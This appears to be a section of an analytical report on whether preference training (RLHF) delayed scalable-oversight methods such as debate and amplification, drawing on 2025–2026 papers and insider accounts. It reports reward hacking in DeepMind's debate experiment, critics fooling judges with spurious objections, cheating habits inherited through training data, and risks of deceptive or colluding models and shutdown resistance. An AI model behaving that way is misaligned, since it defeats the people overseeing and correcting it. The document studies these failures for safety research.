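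The new document is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of its training. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the document with its previous version and finds the two similar in philosophy and practice. He argues that it still consists of principles and rules for action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character. But OpenAI was at least willing to reorganise a document that many teams rely on and to discard most of its detailed style guidance, despite Forethought's reasons for expecting companies to resist such rewriting.

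### Two interpretability teams that changed course

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is a useful comparison because two large teams have publicly given up a favoured line of work. Google DeepMind's team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. In 2024 it released more than 400 of them. About eight months later, in March 2025, the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler tool, a linear probe, at detecting harmful requests, and it made research on them a lower priority.

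Anthropic's interpretability team made a broader change on December 3, 2026, moving from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

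Researchers on both teams had spent years on one approach and built strong reputations in it, yet they announced that they would do less of it. That counts against the idea that sunk costs alone keep AI researchers from changing methods. But the change was fairly easy for them, because no popular product depended on sparse autoencoders and each team had more promising work that the same people could do. A lab that dropped preference feedback would risk making its main product worse. The two teams also announced their changes, whereas a team that stays too long with a weak approach has no change to announce, so such cases are harder to find.

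## Whether preference training delayed the methods meant to replace it

The researchers who developed RLHF already had other methods in mind for systems too capable for people to judge. Critics argue that labs focused so heavily on RLHF that they never got to those methods.

### The original plan

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 RLHF paper, explained in 2023 that he had worked on RLHF partly to get people working on its faults. Since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to respond. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in these deeper problems, because they thought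 training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons.

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, three proposals for scalable oversight, were supposed to follow preference training. They are meant to help people judge work they can't fully check alone, such as a model's 300-page report concluding that a bridge is safe, when the person judging it has one afternoon.

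- In amplification, the judge splits the question into smaller ones, gives them to AI assistants and combines their answers. The developer trains a new model to match what the judge and assistants achieved together, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder questions.
- In debate, two models argue over whether the report is right. If one disputes a calculation, they narrow the disagreement until it concerns a single line that the judge can check.
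- In recursive reward modelling, the developer first uses human feedback to train models that help with evaluation, for instance by checking calculations. People then use these helpers to judge the model that writes the reports.

Christiano argued that debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on RLHF, since all three train a model on expensive judgements. A team that had made RLHF work would therefore have much of the software and skill it needed for the other two.

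Christiano's work took longer than he had planned. He hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year, but later judged that both estimates were off by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, also intending to start with RLHF and then move beyond it with debate. Irving's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to return to theory.

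Christiano doesn't treat progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He thinks each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, such as models giving wrong answers that people can't easily check. But he remained keen on improving RLHF itself, with better feedback from people and AI working together, so improving the method and replacing it were never clearly separate.

### The case that the next method never came

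Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes the fullest case against this record in *What just happened?*. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike had all justified RLHF as a first step, but Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went very far. At Anthropic, he argues, researchers handed more and more of the checking to other models instead of designing ways for people to verify what models do. They replaced human judges with AI judges and then had models write evaluations and help search for harmful behaviour.

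Ngo also thinks the engineering looked much like what a company interested only in capabilities would have done. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said of the company's early chatbot work that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

Ngo saw some of this from the inside, but he relies partly on memory and on his reading of colleagues' motives, which outsiders can't check. His doubts about the successor methods also weaken the claim that any delay did harm. He thinks amplification hid the hard part of the problem in how the assistants interact. He hasn't evaluated the theory of debate closely, but has seen no significant insight in it so far. If he is right, RLHF held up methods that might not have worked anyway, and the real loss was other research, such as the theory of intelligent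 agents that he now favours.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed another part of Christiano's defence, the claim that RLHF wasn't very important to AI companies' revenue. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had brought on the order of $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a similar effect. He gave more credit to the chat format, easy access, and the public's surprise at how far models had come.

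Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was erratic and sometimes hostile. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this rested on an outsider's guess, and another commenter blamed its behavior on poor training data. Still, if Habryka is even partly right, every improvement to RLHF helped sell a product, and anyone proposing to work on debate had to compete with work on RLHF for people and computing time.

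Some critics also worried that RLHF would hide a model's faults and so remove the pressure to fix them properly. Christiano answered that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. That seems right for companies with a product to ship. It is less convincing for the small group of researchers already interested in deeper fixes, since RLHF took up several years of their time.

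Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that skipping RLHF would have been bad science because, if debate seemed to work, researchers would need to compare it with the simpler method to tell whether the arguments had helped or just the human labels. Marks has an interest in defending work like his own, but the later experiments on debate depend on such comparisons.

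### What labs had adopted by 2026

AI judges and expert-written rubrics are now common in training, and models can also write critiques that help human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites evidence that these critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models writing them sometimes invent problems. This is a modest version of recursive reward modelling, in which one model helps a person judge another.

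Debate took longer to show results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier record. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. In a 2023 experiment, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, one team got good results when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, and another got mixed results when the debaters and judge saw the same material. Researchers had also begun training models to debate by 2023, so work on the idea had not stopped.

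Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. As the generator, the model solved a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the generator scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

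With an AI judge and no critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed

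(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. The gain of two points is small, but the stability matters more. A lab that can't check answers also can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that doesn't get worse if training runs too long.

The success depended on careful balancing. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. They cite another team's experiment from about the same time, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

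Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training the models on it. They had a weaker model judge a stronger one's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic clearly improved the judging in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

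| Original proposal | Closest practice by 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Experts break a judgement into a rubric, and an AI model applies it | Repeated rounds in which each new model helps a person answer harder questions |
| Debate | DeepMind's training experiment, and critics that help a judge | Human judges, and tasks whose answers nobody knows |
| Recursive reward modelling | Models that critique or grade other models' work | Evidence that people can still rely on the result when the work is beyond them |

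"Never came" is therefore too strong for debate, though it was fair until recently. In October 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* reported no known case of debate or amplification being used to train a state-of-the-art system. DeepMind's experiment came ten months later, but it was research on an older model and not part of a product's published training recipe. It also used an AI judge instead of the human judge in the original proposal.

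The theory of debate is also unfinished. If a debate can run for many rounds, a judge with little time can in principle verify answers to a very large class of problems, including many that would take far too long to check directly. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that verifying an answer doesn't show how a model would learn to produce it, and that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. Another difficulty is that an argument can contain a mistake but be so tangled that even an honest debater can't find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that is simpler than an earlier solution and has stronger guarantees, but only for problems that are stable enough. Researchers were still proposing basic rules for debate in October 2026, nine years after the RLHF paper.

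### Four explanations for the delay

Preference training may have delayed the methods meant to replace it by taking the people and computing time they needed. Other possible explanations are that the new methods were not ready, that labs chose whatever work was most profitable, or that labs adopted the new methods gradually without announcing a change. Early investment in preference feedback would be the cause of the delay only in the first case.

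It is somewhat plausible that RLHF crowded out the methods meant to replace it, because Christiano and Irving, the leading advocates of amplification and debate, both spent years at OpenAI building RLHF first. But if they needed the RLHF software for those later methods, the years were preparation as well as a distraction.

There is better evidence that the replacement methods weren't ready. Christiano had expected debate and task-splitting to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Experimental results fit this, as they were weak or mixed up to 2024 and better in 2026. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, only the three most capable of the five pairs benefited, but five pairs are too few to separate general ability from the skills that debate needs.

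Even so, part of DeepMind's success came from simple adjustments found by trial and error, such as the word limit and a learning rate four times lower. More researchers might have found them sooner once models were good enough, so both explanations can be true.

Commercial reward explains which pieces labs adopted first. AI judges and rubrics fit existing products and are fairly cheap. Full debate needs several rounds and, in its original form, a person to judge each debate, while amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Debate is most useful for work that no program can check, such as open-ended research, where progress is harder to measure and therefore harder to sell.

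That may soon change. Ngo suggests that the next big obstacle to more capable AI could be grading work that nobody can currently verify. He expects labs to develop oversight good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much stronger ones. In that case, commercial pressure would finally lead labs to adopt the successors to preference training, but those methods would not achieve what their inventors intended.

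Gradual absorption is the most favourable reading for the labs. Critics, AI judges and rubrics use parts of the original ideas, and Marks describes a broader plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. But although an AI judge that applies a human-written rubric saves people time, this doesn't by itself show that people could catch the judge's mistakes on work they can't evaluate unaided.

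Labs' internal records could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful records would show how many people and how much computing time each lab gave to scalable oversight before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and why particular projects ended. If a lab moved people to preference training while its oversight experiments were going well, preference training crowded out the oversight work. If the experiments had already failed, the methods weren't ready. If a lab revived a project only once it seemed likely to improve products, the lab was probably responding to commercial reward.

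Publication counts would be a poor substitute, because the number of papers could fall while the amount of work grows. Marks says he publishes less of his work than he used to, because some of it is routine, some would reveal details of Anthropic's training, and some makes models more commercially valuable. Staff counts would be better, but they are hard to interpret when the same person improves a product's AI judge and studies oversight. The insiders' accounts include only a few details, such as Ngo's two attempts at OpenAI and the existence of Marks's team. DeepMind's debate paper has eleven authors, so it was a serious project, but a small one for a company of that size.

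On this evidence, most of the delay up to about 2024 probably occurred because models weren't ready for the replacement methods. Commercial reward probably explains much of what labs chose to adopt. Preference training may also have prolonged the delay by crowding out the replacement methods, but nobody has shown by how much.

The delay may not have done much harm yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Waiting can be reasonable while the old method still works, but only if the new one is ready before the lab needs it.

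### Why a narrow set of methods is risky

Relying on several methods makes a system safer only if they fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, illustrates this with ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same situations, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single method.

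Real methods fall between these extremes. Suppose a lab has two methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. But if the second fails in 80% of the cases where the first does, they fail together 8% of the time, and the lab has gained little from the extra work.

Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. The table shows their verdicts on four of them. The last column covers techniques that find and alter a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty.

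| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Debate | Altering internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | Robust | Robust | Unclear | Robust |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Robust |
| Models learn to deceive early in training | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Robust | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Robust | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Robust |
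| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Robust |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Robust |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly elsewhere | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

By these verdicts, replacing human judges with AI judges fixes none of RLHF's five weaknesses and adds a sixth, which is that the judge and the model might collude. Labs took this step more readily than any other, but it gives them little new protection, so gradual absorption is less reassuring.

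Debate also shares four of RLHF's five weaknesses. Its advantage is that a rival model might expose a deceptive one. Debate and altering internal activity complement each other well. Together they cover every condition except the last, though debate's cost remains an open question. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on fitting debate into the standard training process. DeepMind made a start with its experiment, in which it trained a model that had already been through pretraining and imitation.

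Dung and Mai stress that these verdicts are rough judgements. A yes-or-no table can't show how likely each failure is, or whether a method reduces a problem without removing it. For example, debate made it harder for DeepMind's model to exploit its judge, even though both methods count as vulnerable when judging is difficult. The paper also assesses amplification inconsistently, marking it as robust to deception and collusion in the table but treating both as possible in the discussion. But the main point doesn't depend on any single entry. Methods that all train a model on someone's judgement of its outputs will tend to fail together when that judgement is wrong.

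Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, a lab would benefit from having another training method ready to make resistance less likely.

### Preparing alternatives in advance

Forethought similarly proposes building "transition infrastructure" for model specs. A company would write alternative specs before it needed them and consult the affected teams. It would prepare training data and tests for the new behaviour, try that behaviour on smaller models inside the company, and perhaps release it to a limited group of users. This would address several obstacles to changing a spec in advance, including the need to reach agreement again and the fear of unknown faults.

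The argument is about behaviour, but it applies fairly naturally to training methods. A lab could keep a small debate project running, or test document training on each new model, while preference feedback remained its main method. It would then have recent results and experienced staff if it had to switch.

Forethought is most concerned about a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If a model's intelligence doubled every week for two or three months, the people in charge would have to make many urgent decisions and would probably keep the existing spec by default. They would have the same reason to keep the existing training method. A six-month effort to develop a replacement would be quick by today's standards, but it would finish after the period of rapid improvement had ended.

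The effects of preference training might also outlast a change of method, because labs train new models partly on text written by older ones, and tendencies can pass from one to the next. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from cases where it hadn't cheated. A second model trained on that reasoning still became more inclined to cheat. A lab that dropped preference feedback could therefore pass on habits such as flattery through old training data. Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed habits to be fairly simple to correct, and broad attitudes to be much harder.

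The obvious objection is that preparation takes effort away from problems that labs have now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing a method takes 10 units of effort and would save 60 if the lab later needed it in a hurry. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of needing the method is above one in six. But if the lab has to prepare three methods because it can't tell which one will work, that takes 30 units, and the chance must be above one in two. Preparations also go out of date, as old comparisons do, so keeping them current takes more effort.

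Trials on small models would cost less but could give the wrong answer. Christiano mistakenly expected results from debate on models that were far too small, and a lab that had tested it only on such models might have dropped it permanently. A reserve method therefore needs occasional trials on a lab's strongest models, where computing time is most expensive and is also wanted by the product teams.
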